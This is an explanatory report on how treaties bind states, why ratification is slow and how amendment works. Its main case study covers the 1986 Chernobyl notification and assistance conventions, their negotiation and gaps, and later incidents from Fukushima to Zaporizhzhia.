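# Rapidly negotiated treaties and mechanisms that bind states without fresh ratification

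## How does a state become bound by a treaty, and what takes the time?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that has force under international law. Treaties are usually slow to make because governments have to agree to negotiate, settle a text, sign it, win approval at home and then give formal consent. Changing the text later normally requires each government to repeat most of those steps. But in 1986 states agreed two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl. And under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control, and the new limits bind every party without anyone ratifying them. Such speed is appealing for AI, which changes from month to month. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 and the Seoul declaration of 2024, two of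 the best-known joint statements by governments on AI, are not binding, as Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed but Not Sealed*.

Most of the ground rules for treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It has 119 parties, and many of its rules also bind other states because much of it codifies existing customary law, as the treaty database LegaCarta explains. The convention's own history gives some idea of what takes the time. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had already drafted articles when the General Assembly decided in December 1966 to call a conference, as the United Nations (2008) recounts. The conference adopted the text in May 1969, with 79 votes in favour according to the American Society of International Law's *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention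 entered into force in January 1980. Getting from mandate to text took about two and a half years, and getting enough states to consent took more than ten.

Many of these rules are defaults that drafters can change. The phrase "unless the treaty otherwise provides" recurs throughout the convention, and the fast procedures depend on that freedom.

### From mandate to adopted text

A treaty starts with a decision to negotiate. At the United Nations, the General Assembly often makes this decision, and a scientific finding or a scandal may prompt governments to act. The Global Health Centre (2021) gives the example of the Minamata Convention on mercury, which was prompted by evidence that methylmercury harms the developing brain. The decision, or mandate, sets the subject and the forum.

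Diplomats then negotiate on instructions from their ministries, which can take months or many years. The General Assembly approved talks on a nuclear weapons ban on 23 December 2016, and negotiators adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 after two rounds, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty on biodiversity in the high seas took nearly two decades, according to Global Issues' *On UNGA margins, world leaders bolster bedrock of international law* (2023). A UN working group on disputes between investors and states received its mandate in 2017 and was still deliberating in September 2025, according to *Time and Compromise in UNCITRAL's Working Group III* (Mehranvar and Berge, 2025).

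Part of the difference comes from which states take part. Every state that has nuclear weapons boycotted the talks on banning them, and it's hard to believe that negotiators would have finished by July otherwise. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks last longer when more countries take part and when those countries come from different regions. The permanence of the deal seems to matter too. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found in a random sample of agreements that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Presumably governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer, though short-term agreements may also deal with easier subjects.

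Negotiating by consensus adds further delay. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, notes that most multilateral talks proceed this way. Each delegation therefore has a reason to propose wording, and the others will probably have to deal with it. In the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, the chair compiled the delegations' proposals into one document and put most of them in brackets to mark them as not yet agreed. The bracketed proposals then had to be negotiated.

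Adoption settles the final text of a treaty. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption alone does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

### Signature

Signature is usually the fast part. Across 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018, Mazzega (2024) found a median of 35 days from adoption to a state's signature. Practical arrangements sometimes delay it. For example, the General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents in December 2025, but the United Nations treaty register listed its signing for the second half of 2026.

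Under Article 12, a signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it, the negotiating states agreed on it, or the state showed that intention. Governments rarely use this option for treaties with many parties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). They normally sign subject to ratification. Under Article 18, a state that has signed in this way only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

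Elsig and Milewicz offer an explanation for why states sign treaties much faster than they ratify them. Diplomats who have spent months on a text press their governments to sign it, partly because they wrote some of it and partly because they traded concessions with colleagues who expect them to keep the bargain. In data on 52 multilateral treaties, states that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not reliably more likely to ratify. However, states may send big delegations because they already care about the subject, in which case the diplomats' attachment explains less than it seems to. In one of the cases Elsig and Milewicz describe, the number of signatories to a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but ratification then dragged on in many of the same states.

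### Approval at home and ratification

The word "ratification" covers two acts. Inside the state, a parliament or some other body approves the treaty as the constitution requires. Internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document of consent, and the state deposits it with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. Only the second act gives consent under Article 14, so a state whose parliament has approved a treaty still isn't a party until the document is deposited.

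*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) gives the usual reasons for requiring ratification. Governments can re-examine what their delegates signed and decide not to go ahead. They also have time to change domestic law, which in a federal state may mean consulting the regions. The democratic argument is that parliament or public opinion should have a say. Each of these is also a reason for delay, and according to the United Nations handbook, there is generally no deadline.

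In Mazzega's data, the median time from signature to ratification is 2.7 years. The median from adoption to ratification is 5.1 years, longer than the medians for adoption to signature and signature to ratification combined, presumably because it also includes states that never signed and joined later. Both figures understate the delay because they exclude states that have never ratified. The median also varies widely between treaties. For example, it was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change and about 13 years for a 1997 convention on international rivers. Ratification was slow in earlier decades too. Korula found that European countries took 4.2 years on average to accept 61 environmental treaties from the 1970s and 1980s, and cites an earlier study of 33 global agreements with an average of 5.8 years.

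The cause of the wait is less clear. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 128 arms control agreements and asked whether treaty design could explain why some signatories never ratify. None of the features they tested (intrusive verification, compliance machinery, and whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral) had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signatures and ratifications. Based on individual cases and earlier research, they suspect domestic politics. In the United States, for example, ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. However, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, a study of the years 1976 to 2020, found that states are slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation. Both results can be right, because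 the first concerns whether signatories ratify and the second concerns how long states take. Demanding treaties may take longer to get through domestic approval.

Ratification can also be slow where parliament is a rubber stamp. Korula expected the communist states of Eastern Europe, which had such parliaments, to differ from the West in how long they took, but found no significant difference. She guessed that rival interests inside the bureaucracy slowed ratification there instead. Governments also misjudge how easily they can ratify. In *Delayed ratification*, a study of bilateral investment treaties, Haftel and Thompson (2013) found that negotiators are most likely to miss obstacles to ratification when political systems are unpredictable.

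### Entry into force

Even a state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for others to do so before it is bound. If the treaty sets no condition for entry into force and the negotiators have agreed none, Article 24 postpones it until all the negotiating states have consented. Drafters nearly always set an easier condition. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join, the nuclear weapons ban fifty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. The test-ban treaty instead requires ratification by every state on a list, including the United States, and is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

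States that don't want to wait for a treaty to enter into force can apply it provisionally. Article 25 permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining, for instance, was to apply provisionally from 16 November 1994 if it was not in force by then. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

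Requiring few ratifications lets a treaty enter into force sooner, but the treaty still doesn't bind states that stay out. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the acceptance to be express and in writing. The nuclear weapons ban entered into force in January 2021, three and a half years after its adoption, but it imposed no obligations on the states that had boycotted the talks.

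### What happens when the parties change the treaty

Amending a treaty starts the process again. Every party may take part in negotiating the amendment, which under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties binds only the parties that accept it. Different parties can therefore be bound by different versions of the same treaty.

In an invented example, countries A, B and C each promise to discharge no more than 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year into a shared sea. When new research suggests that this limit is too high, they draft an amendment lowering it to 50 tonnes, to take effect once two of them accept it. A and B accept it, but C does not. Later a fourth country, D, joins the treaty without saying anything about the amendment. Under Article 40, D then counts as a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the original treaty in its dealings with C.

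| Countries | Limit they owe each other |
|---|---|
| A, B and D among themselves | 50 tonnes |
| C with any of the others | 100 tonnes |

If A discharges 80 tonnes, B and D can complain of a breach, but C can't. If C discharges 80 tonnes, nobody can complain. Because A has a single total, it must stay under 50 tonnes to keep its promise to B, so C gets a cleaner sea without changing what its own factories do. That gives C a reason never to accept the amendment. A second amendment, accepted by only some of the parties, would add a third layer of obligations.

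### Two different problems of speed

Making a first treaty quickly and changing an existing one quickly are separate problems. A first treaty starts with no text and no prior commitment, so every state has to give fresh consent. Negotiators can save time by working faster, letting signature alone bind states, setting a low threshold for entry into force, or allowing provisional application. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions are examples of first treaties. With an existing treaty, the parties may have already accepted a quicker way of changing it, as with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this. Article 11 lets a state express consent by any means the states agree on, and Article 40's amendment rules apply only where the treaty doesn't provide its own. A quick amendment procedure doesn't speed up a first treaty, because parties can't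 use the procedure until the treaty is in force.

*Consensus* means adopting a decision without a vote because no participant formally objects. It is weaker than unanimous support, since a government may dislike a text but choose not to object. A *qualified majority* is a voting threshold above a simple majority, such as the two thirds in Article 9. Some treaties also require separate majorities in named groups of states.

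Under *tacit acceptance*, or an opt-out procedure, a change binds a party unless it objects by a deadline. The Vienna Convention treats silence similarly when a state joins a treaty with a reservation, a statement excluding or modifying some provision for itself. The other states normally count as having accepted the reservation if they raise no objection within twelve months. *Consent in advance* is a state's agreement, on joining a treaty, to be bound by later decisions taken under the treaty's procedures. The state ratifies once, before it knows what those decisions will be.

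## How were the Chernobyl conventions agreed in five months?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted across much of Europe. Exactly five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) and a companion treaty on helping states in a nuclear or radiological emergency (the Assistance Convention). They agreed quickly partly because they could build on earlier drafting work and partly because they were willing to leave hard questions out. The Notification Convention entered into force a month after its adoption because its rules made it unusually easy for states to consent to be bound.

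### The timetable

The talks took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Australia proposed both agreements there in early May. Austria's chancellor put the same idea to his parliament in mid-May, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also called for an international regime for safe nuclear power in a speech on 14 May, so the country where the accident happened was not blocking an agreement.

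| Date | Step | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | The IAEA's Board of Governors decides to convene government experts | 25 |
| 21 July | The experts start work in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August | The experts approve both drafts by consensus | 111 |
| 22 September | The Board sends the drafts to the IAEA's General Conference | 149 |
| 26 September | The General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature | 153 |
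| 27 October | The Notification Convention enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | The Assistance Convention enters into force | 306 |

The experts negotiated for less than four weeks, and governments spent some of the remaining time waiting for the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit. Under the IAEA's rules, the Conference must hold a special session within 90 days of a request from the Board. The Board made its request in June, but for practical reasons it wanted the special session to come right before the regular one, which opened on 29 September. The date it chose was slightly past the 90-day limit, so the Conference began by suspending that rule. Governments had finished drafts by mid-August and could probably have adopted the conventions sooner.

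The Conference did not change the drafts when it met. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Mexico's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, said that delegates had considered the conventions satisfactory from the outset and had put their effort into an accompanying declaration instead.

The real negotiation therefore took place in July and August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report to the Conference, lists the participants and records the experts' last meeting. Experts came from 62 states, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). Iran and Iraq took part while at war with each other. Moser and Rose's findings on trade talks suggest that so many countries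 from so many regions should have needed longer.

The narrow mandate probably helped. The Board had asked for agreements on assistance and on early notification of accidents that could have effects across borders. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted states to report any accident that made them take emergency measures to protect their own population. Some experts opposed this, arguing that it went beyond the Board's mandate, and the text did not include it.

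### What existed before the accident

By 1986 the IAEA had been working on nuclear emergencies for more than 25 years. Its first plan for arranging help after an accident dates from 1959, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. In 1963 four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the IAEA on helping each other. The IAEA also began drafting a wider treaty on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s but gave it up as unattainable, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In 1967 it circulated model agreements that states could use with their neighbours.

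Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to bring governments together to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance, and a group of experts met for five days in the summer of 1982. The prevailing view was that a binding treaty would take time, so the IAEA should first write guidelines that negotiators might later use as the basis for one.

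The IAEA then issued two sets of guidelines as information circulars. INFCIRC/310, from 1984, covers arrangements for states to help each other in a nuclear emergency. INFCIRC/321, from 1985, covers which events to report, what information to exchange and how to plan together for a release that crosses a border. Each circular clearly corresponds to one of the 1986 conventions.

The IAEA's secretariat prepared the first drafts of the conventions, and Austria's expert described the work as transforming the guidelines into conventions. Argentina's expert complained that the drafts did not reflect all of INFCIRC/321, and wanted technical committees to keep working on its chapters about reportable events and integrated planning. The experts seem to have kept the outline of the guidelines and dropped some of the detail that would have been hardest to agree on.

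The conventions took four years if counted from the expert group of 1982. The American expert said that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence of how fast governments can turn existing guidelines into a treaty once they want one, but much weaker evidence of how fast they can write a treaty without them.

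### What the conventions require

Under the Notification Convention, a state's duty to notify begins when an accident at a facility under its jurisdiction or control releases radioactive material, or is likely to. The material must also have crossed an international border, or be capable of crossing one, and the release must be one that could matter for radiological safety in another state. The convention gives no figure for how much radiation matters. As the Dutch expert pointed out, the state that had the accident is the first to judge this and whether another country is likely to be affected.

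The convention covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is. It also covers fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and various uses of radioactive isotopes, including as a power source in space. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in his chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, notes that these are covered whether their use is civil or military. The convention therefore applies to a submarine's reactor, though not to a nuclear warhead.

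If a reactor in country A catches fire while the wind is blowing towards country B, A must tell both B and the IAEA "forthwith" what kind of accident it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can notify B directly or through the IAEA. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, and the protective measures it has taken or planned, and send updates as the situation develops. If B asks for more information, A must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

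If B needs doctors and equipment, the Assistance Convention lets it ask the IAEA or any other party, such as country C. C must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. If C sends a team, B directs the work on its territory and must protect the team from arrest and taxation in connection with that work. Unless the two agree otherwise, B cannot sue C over damage that the team causes, and B must compensate C for deaths and injuries in the team, except where somebody caused the harm by wilful misconduct.

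State C can help state B for free or ask B to reimburse it. The convention does not require state A to pay, even though A had the accident. Luxembourg's expert found it unacceptable that A could help B and then charge B for the help.

Several clauses made these terms easier to accept. A state joining the Assistance Convention can opt out of the main rules on immunity and compensation. Under both conventions, it can opt out of sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Sweden's expert called the terms "rather general" and expected neighbouring countries to agree on the details, including precise trigger levels. That meant 62 delegations didn't have to set one in August 1986.

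### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The hardest argument was about which accidents states would have to report. Most delegations wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a text that would have covered every kind of nuclear accident without mentioning weapons. Iran also proposed a text that named weapons and weapons tests. Two nuclear-weapon states opposed such broad coverage. One was the United States, whose expert later said that until 14 August he had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons, implicit or explicit, on national security grounds.

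The proposals then became weaker. On 13 August Mexico suggested that, for accidents not on the list, parties should agree only not to act against the convention's purposes. On 14 August Spain suggested that each state should decide which other accidents to report. The experts adjourned that evening without an agreement. The next morning, on the last day of the talks, some of them, including Iran's expert, asked the chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, to try again. Van Gorkom consulted the nuclear-weapon states and the experts who had been most active on the question. He had an additional article to propose when the final meeting opened at 4.30 p.m.

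This became Article 3, which states that parties "may notify" other nuclear accidents to minimise the radiological consequences. Legally, this adds very little, since a state hardly needs a treaty to warn its neighbours. Moser calls the provision purely optional. It is close to what Spain had suggested the day before.

Promises outside the treaty made Article 3 acceptable. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated at the talks that they were prepared to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The chairman asked the nuclear-weapon states to confirm their policies at the special session in September. The states that had wanted full coverage got an article acknowledging other accidents, along with political assurances, and the United States avoided any legal duty covering weapons. India gave these assurances as its reason for ratifying in 1988 despite what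 it saw as serious defects in the convention.

The American expert presented his agreement as a major concession. His government still did not think weapons accidents were hazardous enough to justify detailed duties, though its national policy was to report them voluntarily. He said it would be irresponsible not to go one step further when national leaders had called for the conventions and the public urgently wanted them. The Soviet expert said that Article 3 created the conditions for his country to report accidents with nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions when the effects crossed borders, and that it was prepared to do so.

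France's expert did not oppose the deal but regretted its limited scope. He added that his government believed states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security, although the text contains no such exception. Sweden's expert accepted the omission of weapons "only with the greatest reluctance". He still thought the talks had succeeded beyond anyone's expectations, and stressed that the Notification Convention contained binding duties of a type that many states had not owed each other before.

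Italy's expert, the least satisfied, objected that a state would have to report an accident only if it judged that the effects would both cross a border and be significant on the other side. He said he therefore could not join any consensus on the convention's scope, and he reserved Italy's position until September. India's expert said that the drafts suffered from "congenital defects". Iran's said that he had earlier threatened to block the consensus but would now refrain. Yet the IAEA record shows no objection when the chairman asked whether the experts were prepared to approve both drafts, and the drafts were approved. In September, Italy joined the consensus and signed both conventions, while repeating its complaint.

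A vote would probably not have worked better. A majority could presumably have outvoted the United States and extended the text to cover nuclear weapons, but the United States could then have declined to join.

### How the conventions took effect so quickly

A state moving at the median pace in Mazzega's data would not have ratified the conventions until late 1991. The drafters therefore let the conventions take effect before most governments had completed their domestic procedures.

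Article 12 of the Notification Convention and Article 14 of the Assistance Convention let a state bind itself simply by signing. Governments that needed approval at home could still sign subject to ratification, but they had to say so. In a note of 22 September 1986, *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session*, the IAEA secretariat told representatives to hand over a written statement to that effect when they signed, unless the document authorising them to sign already mentioned ratification. If a state provided neither, the secretariat would assume it had chosen to be bound at once.

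Argentina's expert had objected to this arrangement in August because he thought it would make signing harder and that letting mere silence create rights and obligations was a novelty. But no state seems to have been bound by accident. About fifty states signed the Notification Convention on the day of its adoption. The Dutch government's table in its Treaty Database, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway as bound by that signature. At least Denmark and Norway intended this, since their delegates had announced it the day before, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

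Each convention enters into force thirty days after three states have consented. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate questioned such a low threshold, pointing out that the IAEA had 113 members. Of the three states that the Notification Convention bound on 27 October, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations.

Dates in the Treaty Database suggest that allowing states to consent by signature saved about four months. If states could have consented only by ratification, and the three early signatories had taken as long as most, the third ratification would have come on 26 January 1987. Finland and the Soviet Union ratified in December, and Byelorussia and Ukraine, Soviet republics with their own seats in the IAEA, both ratified on that day in January. The convention would then have entered into force in late February. The low threshold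 of three consents saved more time. If the drafters had required twenty, the convention would not have entered into force until early 1988, even with consent by signature.

The Assistance Convention did not enter into force until 26 February 1987. Norway's signature bound it to both conventions, but Denmark signed this one subject to ratification. The Danish delegate cited domestic legislative procedure but gave no details. The reason may have been that exempting foreign personnel from arrest and tax usually requires a change in the law, whereas a government can generally promise to pass on information without asking parliament. If so, consent by signature is most useful for treaties that require little change to domestic law.

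States that could not ratify quickly could also declare, under Article 13 of the Notification Convention and Article 15 of the Assistance Convention, that they would apply the convention provisionally. The Netherlands did this when it signed the Notification Convention. Its provisional application was to begin after thirty days, or later if the convention did not yet apply to at least one other state by then, evidently because the Dutch government didn't want to be the only one with duties. The Netherlands ratified in September 1991, so provisional application covered a gap of almost five years. North Korea declared that it would apply both conventions provisionally because nuclear safety was urgent, and the table still does not show it ratifying the Notification Convention.

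Other governments made less formal promises. Austria said it would comply with both conventions even before they entered into force, and Denmark said it would respect them in the meantime. Japan could not yet sign, but its delegate promised that Japan would promptly inform the IAEA and affected states of any accident in Japan that had, or might have, effects across borders.

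## What did the speed cost, and have the conventions worked?

When the Notification Convention entered into force after a month, it bound only three states. Chernobyl seems to have made governments sign at once without making them ratify any faster than usual. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 50 states that signed on the day of adoption, and the 47 that have since become parties took a median of just under three years to do so. That is slightly longer than the 2.7 years in Mazzega's data on environmental treaties.

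All the states in this table signed on 26 September 1986.

| State | Ratified | Time after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | December 1986 | 3 months |
| United States | September 1988 | 2 years |
| France | March 1989 | 2 years 5 months |
| United Kingdom | February 1990 | 3 years 4 months |
| Belgium | January 1999 | 12 years 3 months |
| Chile | November 2005 | 19 years 2 months |

Because of these delays, France would have had no duty under the convention to warn anyone if one of its reactors had caught fire in 1988. Belgium, which also had nuclear power stations, had no such duty until 1999.

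Participation eventually became wide. The convention had 80 parties in May 1998, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998). It now has 136 (132 states and four international organisations), according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Of those states, 31 have an operating nuclear power plant. Niger and Zimbabwe signed on the first day but did not ratify until 2021, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025. Six signatories, including North Korea, have never ratified.

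### What the drafters left out

The main omissions were accidents with nuclear weapons, accidents whose effects stay within one country, and a numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance". Several governments recorded objections when they joined, which the Treaty Database reproduces. India wanted a duty covering any nuclear facility, vessel, aircraft or spacecraft, civil or military, as well as weapons and weapons tests. Mauritius regretted the omission of emergencies involving nuclear weapons, since their effects across borders could be just as harmful. Italy repeated its 1986 complaint that states should have to report every accident, including purely domestic ones. Saudi Arabia wanted both military and domestic accidents included.

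Egypt and Sri Lanka instead declared that they read the convention's scope in the light of the nuclear-weapon states' promises to report other accidents voluntarily. India went further and said its policy was to treat such public declarations as equal in validity to other international commitments. But of the five states that made the promises, only the United Kingdom repeated its promise in a formal declaration when it ratified, affirming that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of a military accident with effects across borders. The declarations by China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States concern only the settlement of disputes.

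Thirty-seven parties have opted out of the convention's procedures for binding arbitration or judgment by the International Court of Justice, although Iraq did so only in part. Of the nine states generally believed to have nuclear weapons, all except the United Kingdom have opted out. North Korea did so when it signed. A government that suspects one of these eight of hiding an accident therefore can't use the convention to take that state to court without its agreement.

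A slower negotiation a few years later did no better on scope, so the four weeks of talks may not explain these gaps. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked for an outline of a convention on nuclear safety. Experts met seven times before a conference adopted the text in June 1994. Despite early support for covering the whole fuel cycle, including radioactive waste, governments limited the Convention on Nuclear Safety to civil nuclear power plants on land. They did so after what the IAEA's lawyers, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, call "protracted deliberations". The treaty relies on states reviewing each other's reports and sets no specific consequences for breaking it.

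So weapons probably had to be left out of any agreement that included the nuclear-weapon states. The missing threshold is more likely to have resulted from the speed. Technical committees could have kept working on reportable events, as Argentina's expert had wanted, and might have produced a number in another few months, though governments haven't added one in the forty years since.

Some neighbouring states have filled the gaps with agreements between themselves. Novotná and Handrlica point out in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* that a 1998 agreement requires Ukraine to notify Slovakia of any nuclear accident on its territory.

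### Has any state invoked the duty to notify?

In 1998 the IAEA's legal adviser, Larry Johnson, and his colleague Franz-Nikolaus Flakus wrote in the IAEA Bulletin that the Notification Convention "has never needed to be formally invoked". In 1988, when the satellite Cosmos 1900 looked likely to fall back to Earth, the Soviet Union told the IAEA that it would invoke the convention if necessary. After an incident at the Sosnovyi Bor power plant near St Petersburg in 1991, the IAEA collected and passed on information even though the convention was not formally invoked.

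By contrast, the Assistance Convention was in use within a year of entering into force. It was first invoked over a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scrap collectors had broken open an abandoned radiotherapy source. The IAEA and several countries sent help. The IAEA later coordinated help in other emergencies, from El Salvador in 1988 to Venezuela in 1997, whether or not the state concerned had signed.

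No state seems to have formally invoked the mandatory duty to notify since 1998 either, even though three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake that led to the accident struck Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March. The IAEA's seismic centre raised the alarm within an hour, and at 07:21 the agency's emergency centre contacted Japan's nuclear safety agency, the official contact point under both conventions. At 08:06 the emergency centre posted its first message for other governments on a restricted website. The IAEA (2011) reported to its Board that Japan had sent more than 950 messages through this channel by early June.

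According to a footnote in that report, Japan provided its information under Article 3, which lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and did not invoke the Assistance Convention. At least on paper, Japan therefore had no duty to report the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl.

This is hard to reconcile with the text. A state must notify if a release from a reactor *may* cross a border and *could* matter for safety in another country. According to the IAEA, it was evident in the first days that the reactors and spent fuel pools could be at severe risk. Japan's best argument is that the plant stood on the Pacific coast, far from most other countries, but this fits the eventual outcome better than what anyone could have known on 12 March.

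The same question came up in April, when the plant's operator released a large amount of slightly radioactive water into the sea. When South Korea expressed concern, Japan's foreign minister replied that the release did not violate the convention and that Japan had told the IAEA about the leak, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011). The government had also briefed foreign diplomats in Japan a few hours before the release. Its chief spokesman said it had contacted the IAEA instead of individual neighbours because the water was going into the Pacific and would not immediately contaminate them.

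The choice of article may have made little difference to what other governments learned, since even the mandatory duty allows a state to notify through the IAEA. Communication was still imperfect. The IAEA's Director General flew to Tokyo a week after the earthquake, partly to stress the importance of timely official information, and the IAEA sent liaison officers to improve communication with the Japanese regulator.

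### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. No state had reported an accident. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* says that the IAEA's emergency centre formally asked the European networks for their measurements. The samples contained no other fission products, which ruled out a nuclear power plant as the source, and the IAEA judged that the concentrations posed no risk to health. But Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency could not identify the location "without factual reporting" from the state responsible. The IAEA had only two reports from Russia, and one, from Yekaterinburg, showed no ruthenium-106.

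Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian site in the southern Urals that reprocesses nuclear fuel. In November Russia's own weather service announced that a station near Mayak had measured ruthenium-106 at 986 times the usual background level. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, still denied any incident at its facilities, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). An international commission investigated but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, regretted. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, analysed air filters and found isotope ratios consistent with civilian nuclear activity, so the convention's omission of weapons does not easily explain the silence.

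If the source was Mayak, the convention covered the facility, and the release clearly crossed borders. But the duty to report also depends on whether the release could have mattered for safety in another state, and the European measurements suggest it did not. Russia could have admitted an accident and still argued that it had no duty to report it. A numerical threshold in the convention would have settled that argument, though probably in Russia's favour. Italy's proposal to make states report every accident would have required Russia to report it regardless of the effect on other states.

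The case also resembles Chernobyl, the accident that prompted the convention. In April 1986, other countries learned of that accident from monitoring stations in Sweden before the Soviet government announced it. In 2017, they again had to work out from their own air filters that something had happened.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotope power sources". The United States concluded that a nuclear reaction caused the explosion while a Russian team was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*).

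Whether the convention covers the accident depends on whether it involved a reactor or an isotope power source. Berthold Moser reads the convention as covering military reactors, which would presumably include one that powers a missile. But the convention covers isotopes used to generate power only when they are in space objects, so on Rosatom's account the accident probably fell outside it.

Even on the American account, the duty to notify also required that the release matter for safety in another country. Norway found only tiny amounts of radioactive iodine in the air near the border, according to The Moscow Times' *Norway Detects Radioactive Iodine by Russian Border Days After Rocket Explosion* (2019), and this does not prove where the iodine came from. So the duty probably did not apply, although the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* notes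 that the episode raised questions about Russia's openness under the convention.

Russia made its disclosures in public statements, apparently without sending a notification through the IAEA. Officials at first denied any rise in radiation. Three days later the weather service acknowledged levels up to 16 times the norm, according to Finnegan (2019), in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*. Meanwhile, four Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. A deputy foreign minister said sharing the data was entirely voluntary, and the organisation that runs the network agreed, because the test-ban treaty is not in force. Two of the stations later began transmitting again and supplied some of the missing data.

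### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russian forces captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Russia told the IAEA on 2 March that its troops controlled the area around the plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*. After fighting caused a fire at the site, Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA that essential equipment was unaffected and that radiation levels had not changed. The IAEA put its emergency centre on full alert. The duty to notify did not apply, however, because there was no release that threatened another country.

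If such a release did happen, it would be unclear who had to report it. Novotná and Handrlica argue that the convention covers accidents caused by war, since it does not distinguish between war and peace. It places the duty to report on the state with "jurisdiction or control" over the plant. Ukraine has jurisdiction, but Russia has actual control, so they conclude that Russia would have to notify first. This makes sense in practice, because the state running the plant has the information, but it also means relying on Russia to report an accident that its own troops may have caused.

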